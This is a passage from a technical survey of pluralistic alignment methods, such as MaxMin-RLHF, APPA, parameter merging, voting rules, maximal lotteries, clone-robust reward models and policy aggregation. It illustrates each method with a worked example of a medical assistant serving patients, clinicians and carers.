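Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, suggest sampling from a calibrated set of policies so that the system's answers vary as the population's preferences do. Where people legitimately disagree, they suggest showing several good responses instead. This avoids choosing a response at random, but it works only when the choice can be left to the user.

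### Training for the worst-off group

The maxmin rule picks the 6–54–40 lottery when developers apply it to a policy's average results instead of to single answers. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, distinguish these two orders of calculation. A system can combine the groups' scores for each outcome and then average over outcomes, or average each group's scores and then combine the averages. With the maxmin rule, the first order leads to R, which gives every group at least 4 every time. The second leads to the lottery, which gives every group 5.44 on average but gives carers only 2 more than half the time. Kim and colleagues say that the first order suits cases where a single run matters most and the second suits policies that run many times. Both considerations apply to a chatbot, because it runs many times but each patient may ask only once.

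In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) brought the maxmin rule into language-model training. They prove that a policy trained on a single reward must serve a distinctive group less well than the group could have been served. The guaranteed shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more unusual and as its share of the feedback shrinks. In their film-review example, most annotators wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text, but a model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored length.

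Their alternative doesn't need group labels. An expectation–maximisation algorithm assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best explains their choices, refits each model to its assigned annotators, and repeats. Training then aims to raise the reward of the worst-off group.

Group Robust Preference Optimization, also from 2024, adapted the idea to direct preference optimization by giving more weight to groups with a higher training loss. A group whose members disagree with each other will have a high loss however well the model represents it, so this method, unlike the maxmin rule, may prioritize groups that are divided instead of groups that are badly served.

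Both methods change the groups' influence during training, and the example shows why that can work. With weights of 36% for patients, 40% for clinicians and 24% for carers, P, Q and R all have a weighted average of 5.44. The maxmin lottery is therefore also a utilitarian choice at those weights, although the weights alone don't determine how often to give each answer.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) uses the same idea to handle non-linear rules in general, by turning each one into a series of weighted-average problems. Once developers have a policy for each objective, they can solve these problems by combining the policies, with almost no further training. In a small test with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives, the method came closer to its targets than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in four of five weightings. At equal weights, its distance from the target was 0.015, compared with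 0.261 for the variant.

### APPA: rewards from groups that keep their data

A hospital or patients' association may be willing to score answers but not to hand over its members' feedback. Federated learning is a way to train a shared model while each participant's data stay where they are. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, combine it with a rule that gives more influence to groups the model has served badly so far. Each round of training has five steps:

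1. The central model answers a batch of questions.
2. Each group scores the answers locally and sends back only the scores, which run from 0 to 1.
3. The server gives each group a weight proportional to exp((1 − h)/0.1), where h is the group's running average score.
4. It combines the scores as the logarithm of the average of exp(weight × score) and trains the model on the result.
5. It updates each running average to 80% of the old value plus 20% of the group's latest mean score.

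If a fairness index, which measures how equal the groups' scores are, reaches 0.99, the server uses a plain average in step 4.

The formula in step 4 resembles the α family but behaves differently. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so with many groups each weight is small and the exponential is almost linear. The result is close to a weighted average whose weights keep changing with the gaps between groups. A group 0.02 behind another gets about 1.2 times the other's weight, and a group 0.5 behind gets about 150 times. If the medical assistant had always answered P, clinicians would get over 99% of the weight in the next round. APPA therefore behaves much like averaging when the groups are close and much like the min rule, which counts only the lowest score, when one is far behind. It also provides no way to include weights that the groups have agreed on, such as 45%, 35% and 20%.

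Srewa and colleagues tested three small models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on survey questions. The groups were countries in one dataset and US demographic groups in the other. Each model had to predict how a group's preferences were distributed over the possible answers and, in a separate task, rank the answers. It gave one prediction for all groups, so the prediction had to be a compromise. The table shows the score of the worst-served group, from 0 to 1, in five of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and task.

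| Task and model | Before training | Averaging | Min rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries, distribution, Gemma-2-2B | 0.672 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Countries, distribution, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| US groups, ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.255 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US groups, ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |

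APPA's headline gain of up to 28% over averaging for the worst-served group comes from the first row. Much of that gain arose because averaging left that group worse off there than before training. APPA improved on the untrained model by 6%. With the same model and countries, its gain over averaging on the distribution task was 4%. The min rule did better than APPA in the last row, and on one US task with the smallest model it also had the higher average across groups (0.823 against 0.780).

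The min rule is designed for the worst-off group, but it usually served that group less well than APPA did. One likely reason is the order of calculation. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) defines the min rule as taking the lowest score separately for each question. The table instead reports each group's average over all questions and the lowest of those averages. APPA's running averages are closer to what the table measures, so the comparison doesn't show how APPA would do against a maxmin rule applied to group averages.

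The more serious limitation is that a model produced the targets. Many countries answered only some of the survey questions, so Srewa and colleagues used PluralLLM, a small model that predicts a group's answers from a few examples. Its predictions supplied the training rewards and the standard for the final scores. If PluralLLM's predictions for Nigeria are wrong, a model that makes the same errors gets a high score for Nigeria. The modules are also less separate than they look, because the same predictor is used for every group and only the examples change.

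### Merging parameters

Running several models for every reply takes a lot of compute. Developers can instead train a copy of the same model for each group and average the copies' parameters using the group weights. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than one copy. "Rewarded soups" introduced this approach in 2023 for models trained on different rewards, and "personalised soups" used it to match individual users' preferences. Changing the group weights only requires averaging the copies again, and adding a group requires training one more copy.

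If the logarithm of each answer's probability changed in proportion to the parameters, averaging the parameters of the groups' models would average those logarithms, which is the same as multiplying the policies. A successful merge therefore approximates the policy trained on the averaged reward. It combines the groups' preferences in the same way as multiplying, and the merged model has no separate part for any group.

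The proportionality is approximate and holds only for small changes from a common starting point, so the copies must have the same architecture and initial parameters. Shi and colleagues prove that, even then, averaging may be unable to produce the best policy for a given weighting. Averaging adapters can also fail because a LoRA adapter stores each correction as a product of two matrices, B and A. If one group's adapter has B = 1 and A = 1, and another's has B = −1 and A = −1, both make a correction of +1. Averaging the matrices separately gives B = 0 and A = 0, which removes the correction both groups wanted.

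Shi and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, multiplying the models' probabilities gave a total reward 12.8% higher than merging their parameters. For balancing harmlessness against humour, retraining on the averaged reward still did better than multiplying, which shows that the two methods are only approximately equivalent for real models.

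Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained models at six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and at five weightings in between. They measured how closely merging the two nearest of the six models matched each in-between model, compared with using the nearest one alone.

| Method | Average gap in helpfulness | Average gap in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Merging the two nearest models | 1.11 | 1.18 |
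| Using the nearest model | 1.06 | 2.32 |

Merging was closer overall, but it was far off on helpfulness when that objective had 90% of the weight. In five of the ten comparisons, the difference from direct training was too small to detect. The study trained only one model per weighting and used reward models for the scores, so small differences mean little. The paper's advice to train directly when the exact behaviour matters seems right for a medical assistant.

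### Which trade-offs need to be adjustable

An adjustable weight is useful only if the groups want different things. Tsoi and Dönmez asked whether developers can tell before training if they do, using two measurements that need few resources. The first is the conflict rate, the share of answer pairs on which two objectives favour different answers. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores for answers that the starting model wrote.

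The measurements worked well on human-rated data. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.98 and conflicted on 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both at every weighting. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted on 77% of pairs, and no weighting improved both.

On data that GPT-4 had rated, the measurements did not predict the training results. Three objectives had correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 with helpfulness and conflicted with it on 16–19% of pairs, which suggested that they were compatible. But no trained model improved the scores for both helpfulness and another objective. The models had learned to write very long, repetitive answers, and some averaged nearly 1,000 words per answer. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with limits on repetition, the scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Much of the apparent conflict came from how the models wrote and how the reward model judged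 long answers.

They tested pairs of objectives, but developers can count conflicts between pairs of groups in the same way. In the worked example, patients and carers disagree on two of the six pairs of answers, while clinicians disagree with each of the other groups on five. The weight between clinicians and the other groups therefore matters most. When a conflict rate is low, developers still need to check which pairs are in conflict. One of the two pairs on which patients and carers disagree is P and R, their respective favourites.

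### Portfolios of policies

If stakeholders can't agree on a rule in advance, developers can prepare a few policies and let the stakeholders compare the results. Kim and colleagues choose the policies so that, for every rule from utilitarian through Nash to maxmin, at least one policy comes close to the best possible result. These rules belong to the power family, whose parameter p is 1 for the utilitarian rule, 0 for the Nash rule and −∞ for maxmin.

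Suppose the aim is to reach at least 90% of the best possible score under every rule. The algorithm first finds the best policy near the maxmin end. It then searches for the highest p at which that policy still meets the target, finds the best policy for that p, and repeats until p reaches 1. It doesn't have to check every value in between, because a policy's combined score never falls as p rises. So if a policy's score at one value of p is at least 90% of the best possible score at a higher value, the policy also meets the target at every value between them.

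The limit on the number of policies needed grows in proportion to log κ / log(1/s), where κ is the ratio of the highest to the lowest possible reward and s is the required share of the best result. Raising s from 80% to 90% roughly doubles the limit. The limit doesn't depend on the number of groups.

In three tests, Kim and colleagues needed at most ten policies to come very close to the best result under every rule. One test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can call only a few mothers each week, and different policies favour different ages and levels of education. One well-chosen policy reached at least 92% of the best result under every rule, two reached 98%, and seven reached almost 100%, compared with 67% for seven picked at random. Finding the well-chosen seven required solving the underlying problem 69 times,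 but a faster method that solved it only seven times reached 99%.

The staff then choose among policies whose effects on each group they can see, which is easier than choosing a value of p. But they can choose only from the policies in the portfolio. In the worked example, using the weighted version of these rules, R alone reaches at least 85% of the best result under every rule, and Q and R together reach at least 90%. A portfolio built to either standard could leave out P, even though P is the utilitarian winner and patients prefer it to Q by four points. A small loss in the combined score can come with a large loss for one group, so developers should also check that the portfolio includes each group's favourite before asking anyone to choose.

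## Letting the modules vote on candidate answers

Developers who can't compare one group's scores with another's can ignore the scores and use only the order in which each module ranks the answers. Doubling all the clinicians' scores, or adding 10 to each, then doesn't change the result. However, a ranking doesn't show how strongly a group feels, and pooled comparisons lose this information too.

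A language model writes several different answers to the user's question, and each module ranks them. A voting rule combines the rankings, weighting each module's by its group weight, and the system returns the winning answer. The large model doesn't need to be retrained. Modules only have to rank answers, so a reward model can vote alongside a written brief. The main drawback is the computation needed at answer time, because the large model has to write every candidate and every module has to evaluate them all.

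### The worked example under four rules

Patients (45%) rank the answers P, Q, R, S. Clinicians (35%) rank them S, Q, R, P, and carers (20%) rank them R, P, Q, S.

| Rule | What it counts | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First choices | P 45%, S 35%, R 20%, Q 0% | P |
| Instant runoff | First choices, removing the weakest answer each round | P 65%, S 35% in the last round | P |
| Borda | Average number of rivals ranked lower | Q 1.80, P 1.75, R 1.40, S 1.05 | Q |
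| Copeland | Head-to-head majorities won | P 2, Q 2, R 2, S 0 | P, Q and R tie |

Instant runoff eliminates Q, the Borda winner, first because nobody ranks it top. It eliminates R next, the carers' ballots transfer to P, and P beats S.

Pooled training can apply Copeland's rule by accident. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that if developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair of answers, the fitted rewards rank answers by Copeland's rule instead of Borda's. In this example, that step, which looks like routine data cleaning, would turn Q's narrow win into a three-way tie.

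### The majority cycle

The tie arises because the majorities form a cycle. P beats Q by 65–35, Q beats R by 80–20, and R beats P by 55–45. Each group's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. Whichever answer the system gives, a majority prefers another on the list.

Some rules break the cycle by disregarding its narrowest majority. Ranked Pairs accepts the majorities one at a time, from largest to smallest, and skips any that would complete a cycle. Schulze's rule compares chains of majorities and rates each chain by its narrowest win. Both disregard R's 55–45 win over P and choose P. This is a reasonable way to break a cycle, though 55% of people still prefer R to P.

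How often cycles occur depends on how people's rankings vary. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a single reward function can match every majority choice if and only if there is no cycle. They also show that if at least three people rank the answers at random, with some answers more popular than others, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The chance that one answer beats all the others approaches zero slowly, roughly as 1/√n for three people and n answers.

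*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found cycles in human preference data, so developers can't assume there will be none. There would be no cycle if the answers differed only in how cautious they were and each group preferred answers closer to its own ideal level of caution. Checking for cycles is easy, since a list of ten answers has only 45 pairs.

### Maximal lotteries

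Another response to a cycle is to choose an answer at random, using probabilities that no alternative can beat. Imagine a game in which two players each choose an answer in secret. A person drawn at random from the population then picks the answer they prefer, and the player who chose it wins. A player who always chose P would lose 55% of the time to one who chose R. R would also lose to Q more often than not, and Q to P, as in rock–paper–scissors. The best strategy is therefore to choose randomly among the answers. The game is in equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing their probabilities, which are then called a maximal lottery.

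To find it, let the margin of one answer over another be the share of people who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. The margins are 0.30 for P over Q, 0.60 for Q over R and 0.10 for R over P. If the lottery gives P, Q and R the probabilities a, b and c, it has to break even against each of them:

against P: 0.10c − 0.30b = 0

against Q: 0.30a − 0.60c = 0

against R: 0.60b − 0.10a = 0

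The first equation gives c = 3b and the second gives a = 2c, so a = 6b. The probabilities must sum to 1, so P gets 60%, Q 10% and R 30%. S gets nothing because it loses to each of the other three by 0.30. P gets the highest probability because R, the only answer that beats it, loses heavily to Q.

If one answer beats every rival, the lottery always selects it. Liu and colleagues prove that the lottery mixes answers exactly when there is no such winner, and they present this as a way to preserve minority preferences. The worked example suggests that this protection is limited. Clinicians hold 35% of the weight, but the lottery never gives them S. Their average score is 2.5, compared with 7.8 for patients and 6.8 for carers. Clinicians would average 4.8 if the system drew a module at random. The lottery mixes answers because majorities conflict with each other, so mixing does not protect a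 minority that loses every contest.

The probabilities can also jump. Suppose the patients' weight rises slowly and the other two groups lose weight in proportion. When the patients' weight passes 50%, P beats every other answer, and the lottery's probability of choosing it goes from about 64% to 100%. If the group weights are a rough compromise, a jump of that size is hard to defend to the groups that lose by it.

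### Training a policy towards the lottery

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) turned this game into a training method. Developers first fit a preference model, which reads two answers and estimates the chance that a person prefers the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. They then train a policy to produce answers that people prefer to those of an opponent, which is another policy with the same aim. With the usual penalty for straying from the base policy, each policy π tries to raise the following quantity against its opponent π′:

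Pr(π's answer preferred to π′'s) − τ × KL(π ‖ base) + τ × KL(π′ ‖ base)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, doesn't need a separately trained opponent. At each step the opponent is a weighted product of the current policy and the base policy, and the current policy shifts towards answers that beat it. When the algorithm can store a probability for every answer, its KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps.

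In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that without the penalty this training leads to the maximal lottery, if people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random. They tested a related algorithm on Gemma 2 (2B), a small open model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons of favourite colours. In one population, 60% ranked the colours blue, red, green and 40% ranked them red, green, blue. Standard training produced a model that nearly always answered red, although a majority put blue first, while the lottery method produced one that answered blue. Removing green from the list changed the standard model's answer to blue but didn't affect the lottery model's answer.

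With three equal groups whose preferences formed a cycle, the lottery method chose each colour about a third of the time, while standard training arbitrarily settled on green. These tests used one-word answers and known preferences, so they show that the method can reach its target but reveal little about long replies. For those, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a result on text summaries, in which a model trained by Nash learning beat the same model trained in the standard way 59.8% of the time. Summarising text is also very different from resolving a dispute between stakeholder groups.

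Nash learning isn't automatically modular. If developers fit the preference model to everyone's comparisons together, the clinicians have no separate part in it, just as in a pooled reward model. A modular version could use each group's module to predict which answer that group prefers, then add up the predictions by group weight. Developers would still have to retrain the policy whenever a weight changed, whereas a vote at answer time would use the new weight immediately.

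### Near-copies of an answer

Language models often write the same answer several times in different words. Suppose the list also includes a reworded copy of P that everyone ranks just below the original. P gains a full point on the Borda count, because everyone prefers it to the copy, while Q gains only the 0.35 from clinicians. P now wins by 2.75 to 2.15. If people couldn't tell the two versions apart and ranked them in random order, each would score 2.25, still ahead of Q.

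Adding copies can make any of the four answers win a Borda vote. If everyone ranks the copies just below the original, three copies of R make R the winner, by 4.40 to 4.20 over Q. Three copies of S make S the winner, by 4.05 to 3.75, although 65% of people rank it last of the original four. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that in a Borda vote between two candidates, enough copies of the losing candidate will reverse the result, however large the gap, as long as at least one voter prefers that candidate. Pooled training has the same weakness because it also ranks answers by Borda score.

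Under plurality, adding a copy of an answer hurts that answer instead. If the patients split evenly between the two versions of P, each version gets 22.5% and S wins with 35%. Copies can also change the result under Copeland's rule. When everyone ranks the copy of P just below the original, Q loses to both versions and drops out of the three-way tie.

Instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule all withstand perfect clones, meaning answers that every voter ranks next to each other. Real near-copies rarely meet that condition. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how close two answers are to being clones by the share of voters who rank another answer between them. With four or more answers, none of the three rules can guarantee the same protection once that share is above zero. In an instant runoff, for instance, a few voters can decide which answer is eliminated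 first, and that can change every later round.

The evidence from real votes is more encouraging. Delemazure examined Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges' rankings and votes in small deliberation experiments. The closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under the three clone-proof rules. Maximal lotteries are unaffected by exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate copies can change them, however close the approximation.

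### Giving copies less weight

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a remedy for reward models. They represent each answer as a point in space, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. An answer's weight w is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer on the list, so near-copies divide a region between them. The training loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers:

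sum over pairs of w(y) × w(z) × p(y, z) × [−log σ(r(y) − r(z))]

plus a small penalty on large scores. The fitted rewards then rank answers by their weighted win rate, which is the sum of w(z) × p(y, z) over all answers z, counting an answer as winning half the time against itself.

If each of the four answers in the worked example has a weight of 0.25, Q leads P by 0.575 to 0.563. These figures stay the same if a copy of P takes half of P's weight and people choose between the two versions at random. But if everyone prefers the original to the copy, P rises to 0.625 and wins. The proof assumes that people barely distinguish near-copies, so it doesn't cover a copy that everyone thinks is slightly worse.

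Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After the researchers added near-copies, the topic that the standard reward model scored highest changed from romance to art, while the weighted model's scores stayed roughly the same. The researchers built the data to show the problem and say it doesn't indicate how common such copies are in practice.

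The remedy also makes the result depend partly on how similarity is measured. Suppose the measure rates R and S as similar because neither answers the question directly. They might then get a weight of one sixth each, leaving a third each for P and Q. P would beat Q by 0.567 to 0.525, even though the list contains no copies. A measure based on wording could also treat "stop taking it" and "don't stop taking it" as near-copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for the chosen measure. The groups should therefore be able to see which answers the system treats as similar, and to object.

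### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Rachel Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* combines voting with a way of keeping the voters up to date. It has three stages:

1. Developers learn low-rank reward models, in which each person has a few weights on shared reward functions.
2. When a question arrives, a language model writes varied answers, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
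3. Later, new participants answer a small selection of the original comparison questions. Developers keep the shared functions fixed, fit weights for the newcomers and add them to the pool of jurors.

The voters are models of individuals, so a group's influence depends on how many of its members are on the jury. Freedman wants to prevent AI systems from locking in the values of the period when developers trained them, and tests the idea with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries.

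Freedman set the simulated people's values by hand. Each answer has a rating on six moral concerns (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity), and each person has a weight for each concern. The 16th-century population is 75% traditionalists and 25% reformists, the 20th-century one is evenly split between traditionalists and liberals, and the 21st-century one is 70% progressives and 30% conservatives. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* also mentions the PRISM dataset, but the votes in the full paper come entirely from simulated people.

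The method learned each person's weights from 20 noisy comparisons. The learned models ordered 86–91% of pairs of new answers the same way as the person's true weights would. Juries of 30 then voted on ten answers to each of three questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times and recorded the most frequent winner under plurality, instant runoff, Borda and Copeland.

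The answer that won most often was the same under all four rules in seven of the nine cases where the jury came from a single century. When the juries mixed ten jurors from each century, it was the same for only one question out of three. The percentages in the table are the share of the 200 mixed juries that chose each answer.

| Question | Plurality and instant runoff | Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|
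| Should women have the same rights as men? | No, heaven set men over women (55%, 67%) | Extend the vote to women in lawful steps, as they earned it in the war (66%, 66%) |
| Should marriage be a lifelong union headed by the husband? | Yes, he governs the home as a king governs the realm (47%, 41%) | Yes, he earns the final word by providing, but should listen (70%, 80%) |
| Should the state punish witchcraft? | Yes, it is the magistrate's duty (63%, 88%) | The same answer (93%, 81%) |

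On the first two questions, the rules based on first choices picked a hard-line answer and the other two picked something milder. The same happens in the worked example if the list includes the mediator's compromise from earlier, which scored 8, 8 and 7. The compromise is every group's second choice and beats each of the original four answers head to head, and Borda and Copeland choose it. Plurality and instant runoff still choose P, because no group ranks the compromise first.

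Freedman chose instant runoff as the main rule because it withstands clones, but it can reject an answer that beats every rival head to head. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule also withstand clones, and they always pick such an answer if there is one. They look like better defaults for combining stakeholder modules, since developers often hope to find a widely acceptable second choice.

Freedman suggests that the voting rule matters more when jurors differ more, but the results support this only weakly. The 20th-century jurors' rankings were almost as unrelated as those of the mixed juries, with average correlations of 0.08–0.09 compared with 0.01–0.06. Yet all four rules gave the same result on every question for the 20th-century juries. The two single-century cases in which the rules gave different results came from the 21st century, whose jurors were more alike. Three questions are too few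 to test the claim, and Freedman notes that a uniform jury's choice follows largely from the values set by hand.

The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. Among mixed juries of 30, the hard-line answer on marriage won the instant runoff more often than any other answer, but still only 41% of the time. A system with a few group modules can avoid this variation by letting every module vote on every question.

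### Keeping the jury up to date

Freedman also proposes a sliding-window jury. In each period, developers recruit N new people, fit their weights and drop everyone recruited ω or more periods ago. Only the direction of a person's weights matters, because multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. The jury's error is the smallest average distance by which its members' directions would have to move to match the current population. Freedman proves that

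error ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

where δ is the most that the population's values can shift in one period. Estimation error comes from fitting each juror's weights imperfectly, and sampling error comes from having a finite jury. The last term measures how out of date the jurors are. People recruited j periods ago came from a population at most jδ away from today's, and the average of j from 0 to ω − 1 is (ω − 1)/2. With a window of five periods, this term is at most 2δ.

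A longer window gives a larger but more dated jury, and the added size reduces sampling error only slowly. At the rate Freedman expects, the error with six moral concerns shrinks roughly as the fifth root of the number of jurors, so halving it takes about 32 times as many jurors.

The bound covers only values that the fixed reward functions can express, so it doesn't solve the carers' earlier problem that no shared function fits them. It also applies to the jury's values, not to its decisions. In the worked example, Q leads P by only 0.05 on the Borda count, so a small error in the voters could reverse the result.

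### Who writes the list

The modules can choose only among the answers they receive. When their collective preferences form a cycle, leaving out one answer is enough to decide the vote.

| Answer left out | Answer that now beats all the others |
|---|---|
| R | P |
| P | Q |
| Q | R |

Whoever writes the list of candidates could therefore make P, Q or R win under any rule that respects majorities, without changing any votes. Under Borda, leaving out R makes P the winner, although R had no chance of winning. Freedman argues that voting limits an AI system's control over the outcome, because the system can only propose candidates. This is true when one answer beats all the others and the system has to include it. In other cases, the system can sometimes determine the winner through its choice of candidates.

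A language model can distort the list of candidate answers by accident, because ordinary sampling tends to repeat the model's usual views, as Zhang and colleagues found. Freedman avoided this by giving Claude Opus 5 a target on the six moral concerns for each answer. The lists also included deliberate near-copies, such as three versions of the view that God gave women a separate station. All the reported votes used lists with these copies, so they don't show how much the copies affected the results. In a real system, someone would have to choose the targets, and if they left out a group's concern, that group might never see its preferred answer.

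The problem can grow when the result of one vote affects which candidates appear in the next. *Lark* (Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra, 2025) describes a system in which simulated stakeholders rank AI-written plans, and a weighted Borda count combines their rankings. The system copies high-scoring plans, adapts each copy to a particular stakeholder group or objective, and enters the best plans in another round. If the copies stay close to their originals, a plan can gain Borda points because it was copied. The system also lowers the scores of long plans, so the result reflects the designers' preference for brevity as well as the stakeholders' votes.

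In tests on 30 invented scenarios, replacing the Borda vote with simple averaging lowered an AI judge's score by 2.4 points out of 50, and removing the copying and adaptation lowered it by 3.5. So both steps seem to improve the plans, at least by the judge's scoring. No real stakeholders ranked the plans, and the tests didn't check whether copying changed whose plan won.

A better approach is to let the groups help write the list. Each module could nominate an answer, as the agents in Habermolt do, and the language model could add a few compromises. In the worked example, this would guarantee places for P, S and R, but Q would be listed only if the language model added it. Developers could then merge obvious copies, publish the list with the rankings, and repeat the vote with each losing answer removed in turn. If the winner changes, the groups should know that the result depended on which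 answers were listed. Nominations also give a group a reason to put forward an answer it doesn't want, which is a form of tactical voting.

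## Combining policies for decisions that unfold over time

The rules so far are for choosing one answer to one question. But an assistant that helps someone come off a medicine over several weeks makes a series of decisions, and each decision changes which options remain. The groups care about the outcome of the whole series, so developers have to compare policies instead of single answers.

### Deciding one step at a time

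Suppose the assistant first decides whether to start reducing the dose, and a week later whether to continue quickly or slowly. Patients would most like a quick reduction, then no reduction, then a slow one. Clinicians would most like no reduction, then a slow one, then a quick one. Carers would most like a slow reduction, then a quick one, then none.

In the first vote, patients and carers choose to start with 65% of the weight, each group expecting the schedule it wants. In the second vote, clinicians and carers choose the slow schedule by 55% to 45%. The result is a slow reduction, although patients and clinicians, who hold 80% of the weight, would rather not have started.

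Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, studied voting at every step, with moral theories in place of stakeholder groups. In one test world, an agent has to lie to a guard before it can push a man onto the tracks to stop a runaway trolley. If a theory's votes are calculated as if it will also control the next step, it can win the vote to lie and then lose the vote to push, so the agent lies for nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore calculate each theory's future score under the joint policy that the votes produce. With this method, patients in the medical example would foresee the slow schedule and vote against starting.

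Even with foresight, the voting rules have flaws. Nash voting, for example, gives each theory a budget of votes for the whole episode. If there is only one decision, each theory spends its entire budget on it, so the theory with the most weight wins however much is at stake for the others, and a compromise never wins. The alternative, variance voting, solves both problems by dividing each theory's scores by their typical spread. But adding a "doomsday" option that no theory would ever choose changed the winner in many cases, just as adding a flat refusal did under normalised scores.

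The order of calculation also matters for non-linear rules such as maxmin, as the 6–54–40 lottery showed. Vamplew and colleagues point out that for decisions over time, such a rule has to apply to the rewards each group accumulates, not to the rewards at each step.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains policies on several rewards at once, can combine preferences over a sequence of decisions by giving each group its own reward. One rule for combining these rewards, the generalised Gini function, sorts the groups' total rewards from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. The totals must still be comparable between groups, a problem that also arises with one-step choices.

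### A policy as a point

The standard model of decisions over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action. Here each group i has its own reward function Rᵢ(s, a), which scores taking action a in state s. For the medical assistant, a state might record the current dose and symptoms, and the actions might be P, Q, R and S.

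Even simple policies, which always take the same action in a given state, are far too numerous to list. With 243 states and 6 actions there are more than 10¹⁸⁹ of them. A more compact description is the occupancy d(s, a), the share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a in the long run. It determines what each group gets:

average reward of group i = sum over s and a of d(s, a) × Rᵢ(s, a)

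The shares can't be negative, and they must sum to 1. The time spent in each state must also match how often the process arrives there:

sum over a of d(s, a) = sum over s′ and a′ of d(s′, a′) × Pr(s | s′, a′)

These conditions are all linear, so the possible occupancies form a solid with flat faces, called the occupancy polytope. Each point in it corresponds to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the total time spent in s. According to *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), finding the best policy under a convex social cost is then a convex optimisation problem, so any local optimum is also a global optimum. However, developers have to know the transition probabilities.

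With one state and four actions, the polytope is a tetrahedron. Each corner is a policy that always gives the same answer (P, Q, R or S), and every other point is a lottery among these four policies.

### Ranking policies by volume

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses the polytope to vote on policies. A group's rank for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume taken up by policies the group likes less, which equals the chance that the group prefers the policy to one drawn at random. Doubling a group's rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change any rank.

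A policy is q-quantile fair if every group ranks it at quantile q or higher. The max-quantile rule selects the policy that meets this condition for the highest q.

| Policy | Patients | Clinicians | Carers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always P | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Always Q | 73% | 83% | 7% |
| Always R | 27% | 17% | 100% |
| Always S | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Equal chance of each answer | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| Maxmin lottery (6% P, 54% Q, 40% R) | 61% | 49% | 71% |
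| Max-quantile lottery (1.5% P, 63.6% Q, 34.9% R) | 59% | 59% | 59% |

The maxmin lottery equalises the groups' average scores, while the max-quantile lottery equalises their ranks. Neither rule uses the group weights.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for every group, however many groups there are. The proof uses the centroid, the average of all the points in the polytope. Since rewards are linear, the policies that a group likes exactly as much as the centroid lie on a plane through it. Branko Grünbaum proved that any plane through the centroid of a d-dimensional convex solid leaves at least (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume on each side. This fraction is 1/2 in one dimension, 4/9 in two and 27/64 in three, and it falls towards 1/e as d grows. So every group likes the centroid policy at least as much as it likes at least 1/e of all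 policies.

The worst case is a pyramid cut parallel to its base. The centroid of a tetrahedron is a quarter of the way up, so the part above the cut is a copy of the whole at three-quarter scale, with (3/4)³, or 42%, of the volume. This is the guarantee for one state and four actions, and no rule can improve on it. Suppose four groups each dislike a different answer and don't mind which of the other three they get. Any lottery gives some answer a probability of at least 25%, and at most 42% of lotteries give that answer as often or more often. (Alamdari and colleagues use groups with one favourite each, but equal chances would then give every group a rank of 58%.)

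The centroid policy does not depend on the groups' preferences, so it is useful only for the proof. To find the best policy, the algorithm tries different values of q. For each value, it calculates the average reward each group would need, and a linear program checks whether any single policy provides all of these rewards.

### Vetoes and first choices

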